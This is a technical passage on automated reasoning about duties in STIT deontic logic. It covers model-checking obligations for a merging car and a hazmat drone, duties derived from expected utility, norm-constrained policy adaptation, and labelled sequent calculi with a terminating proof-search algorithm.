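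They first checked three missions, and all three hold. There is a future in which the car gets onto the highway, one in which it reaches the exit lane within four steps, and one in which it never collides. Three duties to avoid collisions fail in every state except doNotEnter:

- ⊗G¬collision, the duty never to collide, fails because every action leaves open a future in which another car hits this one.
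- ⊗(G¬collision/G¬collision), the duty never to collide *given that there is never a collision*, sounds like a tautology. It fails for the same reason that the late robot had no duty to be late: no optimal action guarantees it. (The condition has no finite horizon, so Algorithm 2 does not accept it, but the answer follows from the definition.)
- ⊗X¬collision, the duty not to collide at the next step, fails because another car may strike immediately, whatever this one does.

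No choice of weights would change these answers, so the errors in how Algorithm 1 ranks actions do not affect them. The third answer, however, depends on how one reads the model. The diagram's caption describes *collide* as an action the car can take. If that were so, the car could rule out a collision at the next step by choosing another action. The explanation works only if a collision is a possible outcome of every action.

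Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group. Another solution would be to include the assumption about other drivers in the duty, as in ⊗(others comply → G¬collision). The car would then have to guarantee safety only on histories where the others comply, much as the RSS proof assumes a limit on how hard the front car brakes.

They also imagined that the car was an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. The checker reported that the car is permitted to reach the exit within four steps of the start, and the same holds for any number of steps in which the exit is reachable. This is probably because a crash is the worst outcome and every action might lead to one, so no action's worst outcome is better than another's best. Every action therefore counts as optimal, and the car has hardly any duties that could rule out an early exit.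 For the same reason, the car is also permitted to collide at the next step.

The sixth RSS rule holds only trivially at passEntry, a state in which the car may have to yield. The car waits for the right of way on every run from there, so waiting is settled and the car never waits *deliberately*. The problem extends beyond this model. If others always give way at least one moment before the car proceeds, then under the third rule every optimal action guarantees waiting. The car is then free not to wait deliberately only where waiting is settled, unless the condition that it wants to change lanes alters which actions are optimal. A stronger permission, to deliberately ensure that it does not wait, fails because no action ensures this.

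### Adding a second car

In a modified model, the car can merge in a "civil" way, after which it always yields, or in an "uncivil" way, after which it may refuse to yield. The transitions now include a second car, and a collision occurs only if the first car refuses to yield while the second drives aggressively. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried two sets of weights. A dash means that they give no result for that combination.

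| | Original model | Two cars, yielding favoured | Two cars, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three missions | hold | hold | – |
| Duty never to collide, from the start | fails | fails | – |
| Duty not to collide next, at passEntry | fails | holds | fails |
| Permission to exit early | holds | can fail | – |
| Permission not to wait deliberately, at passEntry | holds trivially | fails | holds |
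| Permission deliberately not to wait, at passEntry | fails | fails | holds |

With the first set of weights, yielding is the only optimal action at passEntry, so the car has a nontrivial duty not to collide at the next step. The duty never to collide also holds, but only trivially, in states from which the car can no longer reach a collision. After a civil merge, the optimal histories keep the car on the highway for at least one more step, so the ambulance may lose its permission to leave early. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this ethically difficult, because a requirement to drive defensively rules out an early exit that may be necessary.

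The second set of weights makes refusing to yield optimal as well, so the car gains both permissions for assertive driving but loses the duty not to collide next. No set of weights in this model could give the car both the permissions and the duty, because refusing to yield is the only way not to wait, and it may end in a collision.

### What happens to a duty at the next moment

Duties also change as an agent moves from state to state. An agent that ought to make φ true at the next moment may have no duty to make φ true when that moment comes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that the formula ⊗Xφ → X⊗φ is therefore not valid, although it seems plausible. The robot with the parcel is a counter-model. With the minimum as its accumulation function, it ought to be indoors at the next moment. If it takes the ramp, it is then outdoors on every history still open, so it cannot have a duty to be indoors.

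A duty may disappear even when the agent could still fulfil it. Suppose you ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. Going today is worth 10, never going is worth 5, and going only tomorrow is worth 3, so the best choice today is to go. If you stay at home today, staying at home tomorrow is worth more than going, so you no longer have a duty to visit.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that duties carry over if the agent acts optimally. If it ought to see to Xφ and makes an optimal choice, then at the next moment it ought to see to φ. A duty to see to Fφ also carries over, provided φ is not yet true. These results are weaker than they look, because nobody could breach the duty that remains. An optimal choice already guarantees Xφ, so φ is settled by the next moment.

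One proposed pattern covers agents that have not acted optimally. If an agent ought to secure φ now or ψ next, rules out φ, and can still secure ψ, then at the next moment it ought to secure ψ. This holds only in models where every optimal action after such a lapse secures ψ, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. A designer who wants agents to make up for missed duties has to set the values accordingly, for instance by making tomorrow's visit worth 6.

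The values can also produce a new duty after a breach, without the designer having to write a separate rule for it. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out into the oncoming lane anyway, staying there leads to a head-on crash, so it ought to return to its original lane within two steps.

### Duties from expected utility

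Because dominance ignores probabilities, a remote chance of disaster can block a duty just as a likely one can. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced dominance with expected utility in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. The agent is now a Markov decision process with a known probability for each outcome of an action. The quality of an action K is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) · max Q(K′),

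where the sum runs over the moments m′ to which K can lead, and the maximum over the actions K′ available at m′. When no choices that matter remain, Q is simply the expected value of the histories. The agent ought to see to φ if every action with the highest quality guarantees φ.

In their example, K₂ yields 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its quality is 7.5. K₁ leads to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble that yields 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3. The gamble has an expected value of 6.8, so the agent would take the 7, and the quality of K₁ is 7. K₂ is therefore the only optimal action, and whatever is true on both of its histories is obligatory. Under dominance, both actions would be optimal because their ranges, 4 to 8 and 5 to 10, overlap. Expected utility also removes the earlier problem that an action's range includes the agent's own later mistakes,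 because the formula assumes the agent will choose well later.

If the value of a history is a discounted sum of rewards, these optimal actions are the same as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A designer can therefore use the duties to find out what a trained agent is aiming for. The checker finds the best first actions by value iteration. It then uses the probabilistic model checker PRISM to test formulas such as P≥0.9[F goal], which is true when the agent reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 whatever it does after its first action.

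Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list ⊗_i φ → [i]φ as a law of the new logic and call it "ought implies can". As printed, the formula would mean that agents never breach a duty, as the stringency premise does in the hospital example. Their appendix proves only that some available action guarantees φ.

Even a small model can have far too many duties to read, because listing short formulas can produce more than 100,000. To address this, one tool learns which duties a designer finds interesting. It was tested on "cliff-world", a small grid with a start, a goal and a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Four graduate students in computer science each rated ten random duties from 0 to 100, then rated more over 20 rounds while the tool learned their preferences. At the end, each student rated ten duties chosen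 by the tool, mixed with ten random ones.

The tool's duties scored 66 on average, and the random ones scored 13. An average of 95% of the duties in each student's top quarter came from the tool. Its predictions correlated well with the students' ratings overall (0.77) but hardly at all among its own suggestions (0.16), so it could separate interesting duties from dull ones but could not rank the interesting ones.

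One suggestion was ⊗¬P≤0.6[F goal]. It requires only that some way of continuing would reach the goal more than 60% of the time, not that the agent actually do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that any first action fulfils it. A more informative suggestion was a duty to reach, with probability at least 0.6, the cell next to the start on the side away from the cliff. This duty shows which way the agent heads first.

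In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) represent an agent's beliefs by probability measures and define duties by maximising expected utility under those beliefs. They give axioms for this logic and report that it is decidable.

### Changing a learned policy

In later work, the duty comes from outside the agent's utilities. *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses one in every other cell, so it learns to take the shortest route, which passes a children's playground. The designers then impose a duty to stay out of the playground with probability at least 0.75.

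Under the 2022 definition, the drone would not have this duty, because its optimal behaviour does not fulfil it. The new work instead treats the duty as a constraint on the drone's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state. The program changes the policy in small steps using two gradients, one to make compliance more likely and the other to increase expected utility.

The original policy had an expected utility of 142. Following the average of the two gradients raised the probability of compliance to almost 1 but reduced utility to below 110. Alternating between the gradients, prioritizing compliance whenever its probability was below 0.75, kept utility at almost 120. The probability of compliance then oscillated around the threshold, so a designer who considers the duty non-negotiable would have to stop at a step where it was above 0.75. Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to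 compute, and adapting the policy took roughly 90 seconds. Abbas and colleagues think this is fast enough to adapt a policy while the agent is in use, though they want more experiments.

They also tested the checker on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. The seven running times they report for single duties range from 20.7 to 25 seconds. In another test on the drone, they confirmed a duty that arises from a breach. If the drone ought to reach a checkpoint but flies north instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. They checked this by forcing the drone north and then testing whether it had the duty to return.

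### Marked states and ranked principles

An older approach, the deontic interpreted systems of Alessio Lomuscio and Marek Sergot, needs no utilities. The modeller marks each local state of an agent as green (compliant) or red (non-compliant). The formula O_i φ is true when φ holds in every global state where agent i's local state is green. MCMAS, an open-source model checker, can test such formulas.

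If the modeller of the highway controller marks every state in which the car has crashed as red, O_i ¬crashed is true in every state, including those where another driver could cause a crash, so ought does not imply can in these systems. An agent also has the same duties in every state, because the set of green states does not depend on the current state. Pulling out could therefore not create a new duty to get back into lane.

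In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis and colleagues check an agent's conduct rather than its duties. Their agents are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and the designer ranks ethical principles by how serious it is to violate them. When every available plan violates some principle, the program should choose the one whose violation is least serious. A model checker goes through the program's possible runs to confirm that it never picks a plan when a less unethical one is available. This can show that an agent follows its ranking, which Algorithm 1 does not attempt, but it does not check whether the ranking is right. If the designer ranks damage to property as worse than harm to people, an unmanned aircraft that lands on a crowd to avoid a building will pass the check.

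## A proof system built for searching backwards

Model checking covers one model at a time, but a valid formula must be true in every one of infinitely many models, so a program has to establish validity by finding a proof. It can search backwards by starting from the formula, finding simpler statements that would be enough to prove it, and doing the same for each of those.

Axioms are poorly suited to backward search. Their main rule, modus ponens, derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Used backwards, it replaces the goal ψ with two new goals, but φ could be any formula. For example, the proof that whoever has a duty also has a duty to have it used the intermediate formula □⊗_i φ, which does not appear in the conclusion ⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ⊗_i φ. A person can see that this step helps, but a program would have to pick it from infinitely many candidates. Natural deduction keeps modus ponens and adds proofs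 by contradiction, where the program must also guess which contradiction to look for.

Gentzen's other invention, the sequent calculus, suits the task better. A sequent φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ₁, …, ψₖ means that if everything on the left is true, at least one formula on the right is true. Nearly all the rules take a formula apart. The exception is *cut*, which corresponds to proving a lemma φ, using φ to prove the goal, and then dropping φ. Lyon and van Berkel (2019) point out in *Automating Agential Reasoning* that a backward search that uses cut has to guess φ and may never end.

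Without cut, a well-designed calculus has the subformula property, meaning that every formula in a proof is part of the formula being proved. The program then has only finitely many formulas to consider. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) states that ordinary sequents are too weak to achieve this for STIT logic. This is because an ordinary sequent describes a single world, while the truth of [i]φ depends on several.

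### Naming the worlds

A labelled sequent names the worlds it describes. It has the form 𝓡 ⇒ Γ, where Γ contains labelled formulas such as w:φ ("φ is true at w") and 𝓡 contains two kinds of statement about the labels:

- R_i wu: w and u lie in the same choice cell of agent i.
- I_i u: u is ideal for agent i.

A sequent 𝓡 ⇒ Γ is valid if, for every model and every assignment of labels to worlds, at least one formula in Γ is true whenever everything in 𝓡 is true. To prove φ, we start from the sequent ⇒ w:φ.

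Lyon and van Berkel reduce the number of rules by allowing negation only in front of atomic sentences. Each operator then needs a partner to express its negation. □ is paired with ◇, [i] with ⟨i⟩ ("in some world of i's present choice cell"), and ⊗_i with ⊖_i ("in some world that is ideal for i"). The negation of ⊗_i p is therefore ⊖_i ¬p, and φ → ψ becomes ¬φ ∨ ψ.

They read ⊖_i φ as a permission for i to see to it that φ. This reading can mislead. In the cyclist example, ⊖_j collision is true because w3 is ideal for Jade, but no choice of hers guarantees a collision. The formula means only that Jade has no duty to prevent one.

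Each clause in the definition of truth now becomes a rule:

| Formula | To prove | it is enough to prove |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:φ ∨ ψ, Γ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:φ, w:ψ, Γ |
| φ ∧ ψ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:φ ∧ ψ, Γ | both 𝓡 ⇒ w:φ, Γ and 𝓡 ⇒ w:ψ, Γ |
| □φ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:□φ, Γ | 𝓡 ⇒ u:φ, Γ (u new) |
| ◇φ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:◇φ, Γ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:◇φ, u:φ, Γ |
| [i]φ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:[i]φ, Γ | 𝓡, R_i wu ⇒ u:φ, Γ (u new) |
| ⟨i⟩φ | 𝓡, R_i wu ⇒ w:⟨i⟩φ, Γ | 𝓡, R_i wu ⇒ w:⟨i⟩φ, u:φ, Γ |
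| ⊗_i φ | 𝓡 ⇒ w:⊗_i φ, Γ | 𝓡, I_i u ⇒ u:φ, Γ (u new) |
| ⊖_i φ | 𝓡, I_i u ⇒ w:⊖_i φ, Γ | 𝓡, I_i u ⇒ w:⊖_i φ, u:φ, Γ |

A branch of the proof closes when p and ¬p both appear on the right with the same label, since one of the two must be true.

To show that φ holds throughout i's choice cell at w, the rule for [i] takes an arbitrary world u in the cell and requires a proof of φ there. The label u must be new so that the world is arbitrary. Without this condition, we could "prove" that whatever is true is settled. For example, the formula p → □p becomes ¬p ∨ □p, which leads to ⇒ w:¬p, w:□p. If the rule for □ could reuse w, the next line would be ⇒ w:¬p, w:p, and the branch would close. With a new label, the next line is ⇒ w:¬p, u:p, which does not close.

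The rules for ◇, ⟨i⟩ and ⊖_i instead test φ at a world that already has a label, because φ only needs to hold at one suitable world. They also keep the original formula so that the proof search can try another world later if necessary.

### Turning conditions on models into rules

The conditions on choice cells and ideal worlds need rules too. Van Berkel and Lyon's 2019 calculus for basic STIT logic uses a general recipe that turns any condition of the form "if these facts hold, there are worlds for which at least one of the following holds" into a rule. The "if" facts stay on the left of the sequent. Each alternative in the "then" part gives one premise, with that alternative's facts added on the left. Any world whose existence the condition requires gets a new label.

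| Condition | To prove | it is enough to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Every world shares a cell with itself | 𝓡 ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, R_i ww ⇒ Γ |
| Two worlds that share a cell with w share one with each other | 𝓡, R_i wu, R_i wv ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, R_i wu, R_i wv, R_i uv ⇒ Γ |
| Independence of agents | 𝓡 ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, R_1 w₁u, …, R_n wₙu ⇒ Γ (u new) |
| Existence: some world is ideal for i | 𝓡 ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, I_i u ⇒ Γ (u new) |
| Closure: a cell with one ideal world is ideal throughout | 𝓡, R_i wu, I_i w ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, R_i wu, I_i w, I_i u ⇒ Γ |
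| Limited choice: i has at most k choices | 𝓡 ⇒ Γ | 𝓡, R_i w_m w_j ⇒ Γ for every pair with 0 ≤ m < j ≤ k |

Under the first two conditions, R_i divides the worlds into cells. The requirement that ideal worlds belong to the present moment needs no rule of its own, because every label stands for a world of that moment.

Limited choice is the only condition in the table with several alternatives. If agent i has at most k choices, then among any k + 1 worlds at least two must share a cell. The condition doesn't specify which two, so the proof has to succeed for every pair. The rule therefore has one premise for each of the k(k+1)/2 pairs, and each use splits the proof into one branch when k = 1, three when k = 2 and 55 when k = 10. The calculus omits the rule when there is no limit.

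### "Ought implies can", line by line

The formula ⊗_i p → ◇[i]p becomes ⊖_i ¬p ∨ ◇[i]p. By the subformula property, a proof of it can contain only six formulas: the whole formula, ⊖_i ¬p, ◇[i]p, [i]p, ¬p and p. Lyon and van Berkel's proof runs as follows, from the conclusion backwards. Δ stands for the two formulas x:⊖_i ¬p and x:◇[i]p, which stay on the right from line 2 onwards.

| Line | Sequent still to prove | Rule that leads to it |
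|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⇒ x:⊖_i ¬p ∨ ◇[i]p | (the goal) |
| 2 | ⇒ Δ | ∨ |
| 3 | I_i z ⇒ Δ | existence, with z new |
| 4 | I_i z ⇒ Δ, z:[i]p | ◇, trying z |
| 5 | I_i z, R_i zu ⇒ Δ, u:p | [i], with u new |
| 6 | I_i z, R_i zu, I_i u ⇒ Δ, u:p | closure |
| 7 | I_i z, R_i zu, I_i u ⇒ Δ, u:p, u:¬p | ⊖_i, using u |

Line 7 has both p and ¬p at u, so the proof is complete. The label z stands for an ideal world and u for an arbitrary world in its cell, so this proof is the earlier argument about ideal cells written out in full.

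The independence rule does similar work when there are two agents. Sledgehammer failed to prove the independence axiom in Meder's embedding, but a backward search with these rules has little to guess. Take the simpler claim that if agent 1 can secure p and agent 2 can secure q, then p and q can be true together:

1. Without implications, the claim is □⟨1⟩¬p ∨ □⟨2⟩¬q ∨ ◇(p ∧ q). The rule for ∨ separates its three parts.
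2. The rule for □, used twice with new labels u and v, leaves u:⟨1⟩¬p, v:⟨2⟩¬q and w:◇(p ∧ q) on the right.
3. Independence adds a new world z that shares agent 1's cell with u and agent 2's cell with v.
4. The rules for ⟨1⟩ and ⟨2⟩ add z:¬p and z:¬q.
5. The rule for ◇, trying z, adds z:p ∧ q.
6. The rule for ∧ splits the proof into two branches. One has p and ¬p at z, the other q and ¬q, so both close.

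The axiom itself has [1]p ∧ [2]q in place of p ∧ q. Its proof takes a few more steps with the first two rules for cells.

### Properties that make the search work

Lyon and van Berkel rely on four properties of the calculus, each of which helps the search in a different way.

*Soundness* means that everything provable is valid. We can check it one rule at a time, by confirming that whenever a rule's conclusion fails in a model, some premise fails in that model too. A finished proof is therefore a certificate that a short program containing only the rules can check, so we don't need to trust the much longer program that found it.

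*Completeness* means that every valid formula has a proof. A program that tried every possible proof in turn would therefore eventually prove any valid formula, but it might run forever on an invalid one.

*Invertibility* means that if a rule's conclusion is provable, all its premises are too, with proofs of no greater height. So a backward step never turns a provable goal into an unprovable one. If the program tries x instead of z in line 4 above, it adds the useless formula x:[i]p but can still try z later. In many ordinary sequent calculi for necessity, the rule for □ discards most of the sequent, so after a wrong move the program has to go back and try something else.

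The cut rule derives 𝓡 ⇒ Γ from 𝓡 ⇒ w:φ, Γ and 𝓡 ⇒ w:¬φ, Γ. *Cut admissibility* means that anything provable with this rule is also provable without it, so the program can ignore lemmas.

This also gives a way to prove completeness from Murakami's axioms. We first derive each axiom in the calculus. For modus ponens, suppose we have proofs of ⇒ w:φ and ⇒ w:¬φ ∨ ψ. Inverting the rule for ∨ turns the second into ⇒ w:¬φ, w:ψ, and a cut on φ gives ⇒ w:ψ. Every proof from the axioms can therefore be translated into a proof in the calculus with cuts, and the cuts can then be eliminated.

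A proof without lemmas can be far longer. It may also be harder to follow, because it has to repeat an argument that a person would state once. The labels make it a little easier to follow, since each line can be read as a step in an argument about possible outcomes, as in the proof above.

### Earlier calculi for STIT logic

Heinrich Wansing published tableaux for STIT logic with several agents in 2006. A tableau starts from the assumption that a formula is false and splits that assumption into cases until each case contains a contradiction, much like a sequent proof read backwards. Wansing did not specify an algorithm that always reaches an answer.

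Van Berkel and Lyon describe their first 2019 calculus as a simplification of these tableaux. In his thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), Tim Lyon counts it among the first cut-free labelled calculi for traditional STIT logic with several agents. The paper that introduced it also gave calculi for two logics with time, which answered a question Wansing had left open. One of these is Lorini's logic, whose infinite models Nitpick could not handle. Such models do not prevent proofs in the calculus, because the proofs are always finite.

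The second 2019 paper, *Automating Agential Reasoning*, added the rule for limited choice and replaced the two rules for cells with a *propagation rule*. Suppose 𝓡 contains R_i wu and R_i wv, and the proof has to carry φ from u:⟨i⟩φ to v. The older calculus must first add R_i uv. The propagation rule can follow any path of R_i statements in either direction, so it goes from u through w to v without this step. Proofs become shorter, and the program no longer has to fill in every link between labels.

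With these rules, Lyon and van Berkel obtained a search that always ends, but only for a single agent. In that case, the labels in a proof form a forest, in which each new label is linked to at most one older label. With two or more agents, the independence rule links one new label to an older label for each agent, so the labels no longer form a forest.

Sara Negri and Edi Pavlović published another labelled calculus in 2020, for an agent's *deliberate* seeing to it (the operator D of the driving examples). It keeps the branching tree of moments and histories, so it needs considerably more rules, and it has no "ought" operator. They also intended its proof search to always end, but Lyon and van Berkel dispute that it does.

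Van Berkel and Lyon's study of ought-implies-can introduced duties into the labelled calculi. Lyon's thesis then presented the calculus described above, and the 2024 article built a search algorithm on it.

### Ten readings, sixteen calculi

Because each condition has its own rule, we can change the logic by adding or removing rules. If we remove the rules for ⊗_i, ⊖_i, existence and closure, the calculus covers Belnap, Perloff and Xu's original logic of choice. Van Berkel and Lyon also add or remove rules to compare their ten readings of "ought implies can".

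Their starting point is a weaker logic in which a model may contain several moments and an ideal world may lie outside the present one. What is ideal could then be out of everybody's reach. They consider four optional conditions:

- *existence*: there is an ideal world
- *realizability*: all ideal worlds belong to the present moment
- *closure*: a cell with one ideal world is ideal throughout
- *ideal choice*: at least one cell is ideal throughout.

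Each condition may be included or left out, which gives sixteen calculi, some of them equivalent. The table shows which conditions van Berkel and Lyon add to prove each reading.

| What "can" means | Formula | Conditions added |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | ⊗_i φ → ¬⊗_i ¬φ | existence |
| Actually possible | ⊗_i φ → ◇φ | existence, realizability |
| Within i's ability | ⊗_i φ → ◇[i]φ | realizability, ideal choice |
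| Violable | (⊗_i φ ∧ ◇¬φ) → ◇¬φ | none |
| Open to refraining | (⊗_i φ ∧ ◇¬φ) → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | none |
| Opportunity | (⊗_i φ ∧ ◇¬φ) → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | existence, realizability |
| Ability and opportunity | (⊗_i φ ∧ ◇¬φ) → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | realizability, ideal choice |
| Under i's control | (⊗_i φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | realizability, ideal choice |
| Ought to be possible | ⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ◇φ | none |
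| Ought to be within i's ability | ⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ◇[i]φ | closure |

Someone tied to a chair cannot open the window, so a duty to open it would be logically possible to fulfil but not actually possible. An eclipse of the moon may be actually possible, but no agent can bring it about. Some philosophers reject even the weakest demand, that duties be logically possible to fulfil. E. J. Lemmon thought that genuine moral dilemmas exist, which would mean that duties can contradict each other.

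The "violable" reading is trivially true because its conclusion is already part of its "if" clause. Van Berkel and Lyon had to add ◇¬φ to that clause to exclude duties that nobody could breach, such as Jade's duty to ride left or not left. They admit that this may look ad hoc. The added condition in effect restricts what counts as a duty and does not show that duties must be violable.

The restriction still affects which duties remain. Ross's paradox gives Jade an odd duty to ride left or collide with Kai. Jade can guarantee this disjunction by riding left, and it is false if both ride right, so it counts as a duty under "ability and opportunity". It does not count under "control", because Jade cannot make it false without Kai's cooperation. But "control" does not remove every such duty. Someone who ought to post a letter can make "post it or burn it" false by keeping the letter, so that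 duty remains.

Horty's logic has existence, realizability and closure, and proves all ten readings. It is stronger than ability requires, because the proof above also works in the weaker calculus with realizability and ideal choice. There, line 3 introduces z as a member of a wholly ideal cell, realizability connects z to the present moment so that the rule for ◇ can use it, and line 6 marks u as ideal. The step in line 6 is allowed only for cells introduced in this way. An ideal world in any other cell may share it with non-ideal worlds, so ⊗_i φ → ⊗_i [i]φ is not provable. What ought to be the case for an agent therefore differs from what the agent ought to see to, unless closure is added.

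The ordering of the calculi supports van Berkel and Lyon's endorsement principle, that anyone who accepts one reading must also accept the readings its calculus proves. For example, anyone who accepts ability must also accept logical and actual possibility. The calculus for ability also proves the last reading in the table. Van Berkel and Lyon say that this reading is independent of all three, but it is independent only of the two kinds of possibility. Under realizability, every ideal world belongs to the present moment. If i can guarantee φ at this moment, ◇[i]φ is true at all the moment's worlds, including the ideal ones.

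To show that one reading does not follow from another, they run the proof search by hand and turn the failed search into a counter-model. They do this for the last reading in the calculus that has existence alone. Their model has four worlds, but three are enough. Let w be alone in its moment, and let v and z form another moment, in which agent 1 has only one choice. Let v be the only ideal world for all three worlds, and let p hold at v but not at z. At w, it ought to be the case for agent 1 that p. But at v, none of agent 1's choices guarantees p, so at w it is not the case that agent 1 ought to be able to guarantee p.

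The search behind this example never ends by itself. In this calculus, every world must have an ideal world, which must have one of its own, so the existence rule can keep adding labels forever, even though the formulas come from a finite set. Van Berkel and Lyon stopped the search when they could see from the rules that no further step would close the proof.

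## Making proof search stop and reading off a counter-model

In the completeness proof for their sixteen calculi, van Berkel and Lyon let the search apply every rule repeatedly, and if it never closes, they build a counter-model from an infinite branch. This proves that a counter-model exists, but a program that worked this way would never finish building it. A program also cannot rely on a person to notice when a search has become hopeless, so it needs a test for when it has searched far enough.

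### A search that never ends

A backward search can be read as an attempt to build a counter-model. Each formula on the right of a sequent belongs to a world and must be false there. If p and ¬p must both be false at the same world, the attempt fails. If every attempt fails, the record of the search is a proof.

Lyon and van Berkel use the formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q to show how such a search can run forever. The formula means that agent 1 can guarantee p or agent 2 can guarantee q. It is not valid, since it fails in a model with a single world where p and q are both false. We assume two agents with at most two choices each, and leave out the rules for ideal worlds because the formula contains no duties.

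For the formula to be false, [1]p and [2]q must be false at every world. Each of agent 1's cells therefore needs a world where p is false, and each of agent 2's cells needs a world where q is false. I will call such a world a *witness*. When a cell has no witness yet, the rule for [1] or [2] adds a new world to it. Starting from w, the search can go like this:

| New world | Joins the cell of | Must be false there | Cells then merged |
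|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | w, for agent 1 | p | none |
| u1 | w, for agent 2 | q | none |
| u2 | u0, for agent 2 | q | agent 1's {w, u0} and {u1} |
| u3 | u2, for agent 1 | p | agent 2's {w, u1} and {u0, u2} |
| u4 | u3, for agent 2 | q | agent 1's {w, u0, u1} and {u2, u3} |

The limit on choices causes the mergers. When u2 appears, agent 1 has three cells, {w, u0}, {u1} and {u2}. The rule for limited choice opens a branch for each way of merging two of them, and the table shows the branch that merges the two older cells. This leaves u2 alone in a cell without a witness for agent 1, so the search adds u3. u3 is then alone in a cell of agent 2, so the search adds u4, and this repeats forever.

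Another branch puts u2 in the same cell as u0, and the search can then finish with five worlds. A program that explores one branch at a time may never reach that branch. Without a limit on choices, no cells merge and no such branch exists, because every witness for one agent opens a new cell for the other.

With a single agent, the search stops without any test for loops because it runs out of worlds to add. In the forest of labels that Lyon and van Berkel used for this case in 2019, each tree stands for one choice cell. One witness is enough for a whole tree, so a tree needs at most one new world for each formula of the form [1]φ. Each formula □φ starts at most one new tree.

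### Shared worlds, family trees and blocking

The 2024 algorithm, called Prove, handles several agents by restricting how new worlds arise.

Formulas with □ and ⊗_i are the easy case because they have the same truth value at every world in the moment. When one appears at another world, the algorithm moves it to the starting world w before adding a witness, so each such formula needs at most one witness.

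The independence rule takes one world per agent and adds a *shared world* that lies in each agent's cell at the world taken for that agent. If the rule could also take shared worlds as input, it could keep adding worlds forever, even without any other rule being applied. The algorithm therefore applies it only to worlds that other rules have introduced, which is enough. Suppose the rule has made a shared world x from a (for agent 1) and b (for agent 2), and we need a world in both agent 1's cell at x and agent 2's cell at c. Agent 1's cell at x is the same as at a, so the shared world for a and c lies in both cells.

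If a shared world needs a witness for some formula [i]φ, the algorithm attaches the witness to the world from which the shared world got its cell for agent i. In the example, a witness for [1]p at x would become a child of a.

The algorithm keeps a *generation tree* with w as its root. The children of w include the witnesses for formulas with □ and ⊗_i, and any ideal worlds that the existence rule adds. A witness for [i]φ at an ordinary world u is a child of u. Shared worlds do not appear in the tree. For the search in the table, u0 and u1 are children of w, u2 is a child of u0, and u3 is a child of u2.

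The loop check looks for repetition along a path of this tree. An ancestor v *directly blocks* a world u when three conditions hold:

- v is not the root
- v and u have exactly the same formulas on their lists
- v and u are ideal for exactly the same agents.

All worlds below a directly blocked world are *indirectly blocked*. The algorithm does not apply the rule for [i] at a blocked world. In the example, the lists at u0 and u3 both consist of p, [1]p and [2]q, so u0 blocks u3 and the rule does not add u4.

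A block may be temporary because lists grow during the search, for instance when a formula ◇φ adds φ to every world, so u may gain a formula that v lacks. The exception for the root means that its children can never be blocked, since they have no other ancestor. This ensures that the witnesses for □ and ⊗_i remain when the algorithm builds the counter-model.

Lyon and van Berkel adapted this check from two earlier methods, one for description logics and one for a family of modal logics known as grammar logics. *Countermodels from Sequent Calculi in Multi-Modal Logics* (Garg, Genovese and Negri, 2012) had already given a procedure that produces counter-models by backward search with labelled sequents. The procedure has its own termination condition and covers several logics, including K, T, K4 and S4. These logics lack the independence condition that makes STIT logic with several agents awkward.

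### When there is nothing left to do

The search gives up on finding a proof when it reaches a *stable* sequent, in which every rule has already had its effect. For formulas, stability means the following:

| If this is on the list at w | stability requires |
|---|---|
| φ | ¬φ is not on the list at w |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ and ψ are both on the list at w |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ or ψ is on the list at w |
| ◇φ | φ is on every world's list |
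| □φ | φ is on the list of some unblocked world |
| ⟨i⟩φ | φ and ⟨i⟩φ are on the list of every world in i's cell at w |
| [i]φ, with w unblocked | φ is on the list of some world in i's cell at w |
| ⊖_i φ | φ is on the list of every world marked as ideal for i |
| ⊗_i φ | φ is on the list of some unblocked world marked as ideal for i |

(The article prints the last condition with ⊖_i in place of ⊗_i, which is plainly a misprint.)

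The relations must also be complete. All the links within a cell must be present, and if one world in a cell is ideal, all of them must be. Each agent must have an unblocked ideal world and must not exceed the limit on choices, if there is one. Every combination of ordinary worlds must have its shared world.

### The algorithm in outline

Prove takes a sequent, performs one missing step, and calls itself on the result. At the start, the list at w contains only the input formula.

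```
Prove(sequent):
  If φ and ¬φ are on the same list, return TRUE.
  If the sequent is stable, return FALSE.
  Otherwise do the first of these steps that applies.
```

Phase 1 of the search deals with relations between existing worlds. It adds any missing link within a choice cell and marks a world as ideal if its cell contains an ideal world. If an agent has too many cells, it tries each way of linking two of the worlds concerned.

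Phase 2: formulas at existing worlds
    - For φ ∨ ψ, add both φ and ψ.
    - For φ ∧ ψ, try φ and try ψ.
    - For ◇φ, add φ to another world's list.
    - For ⟨i⟩φ, add φ and ⟨i⟩φ at another world in the cell.
    - For ⊖_i φ, add φ at another ideal world.

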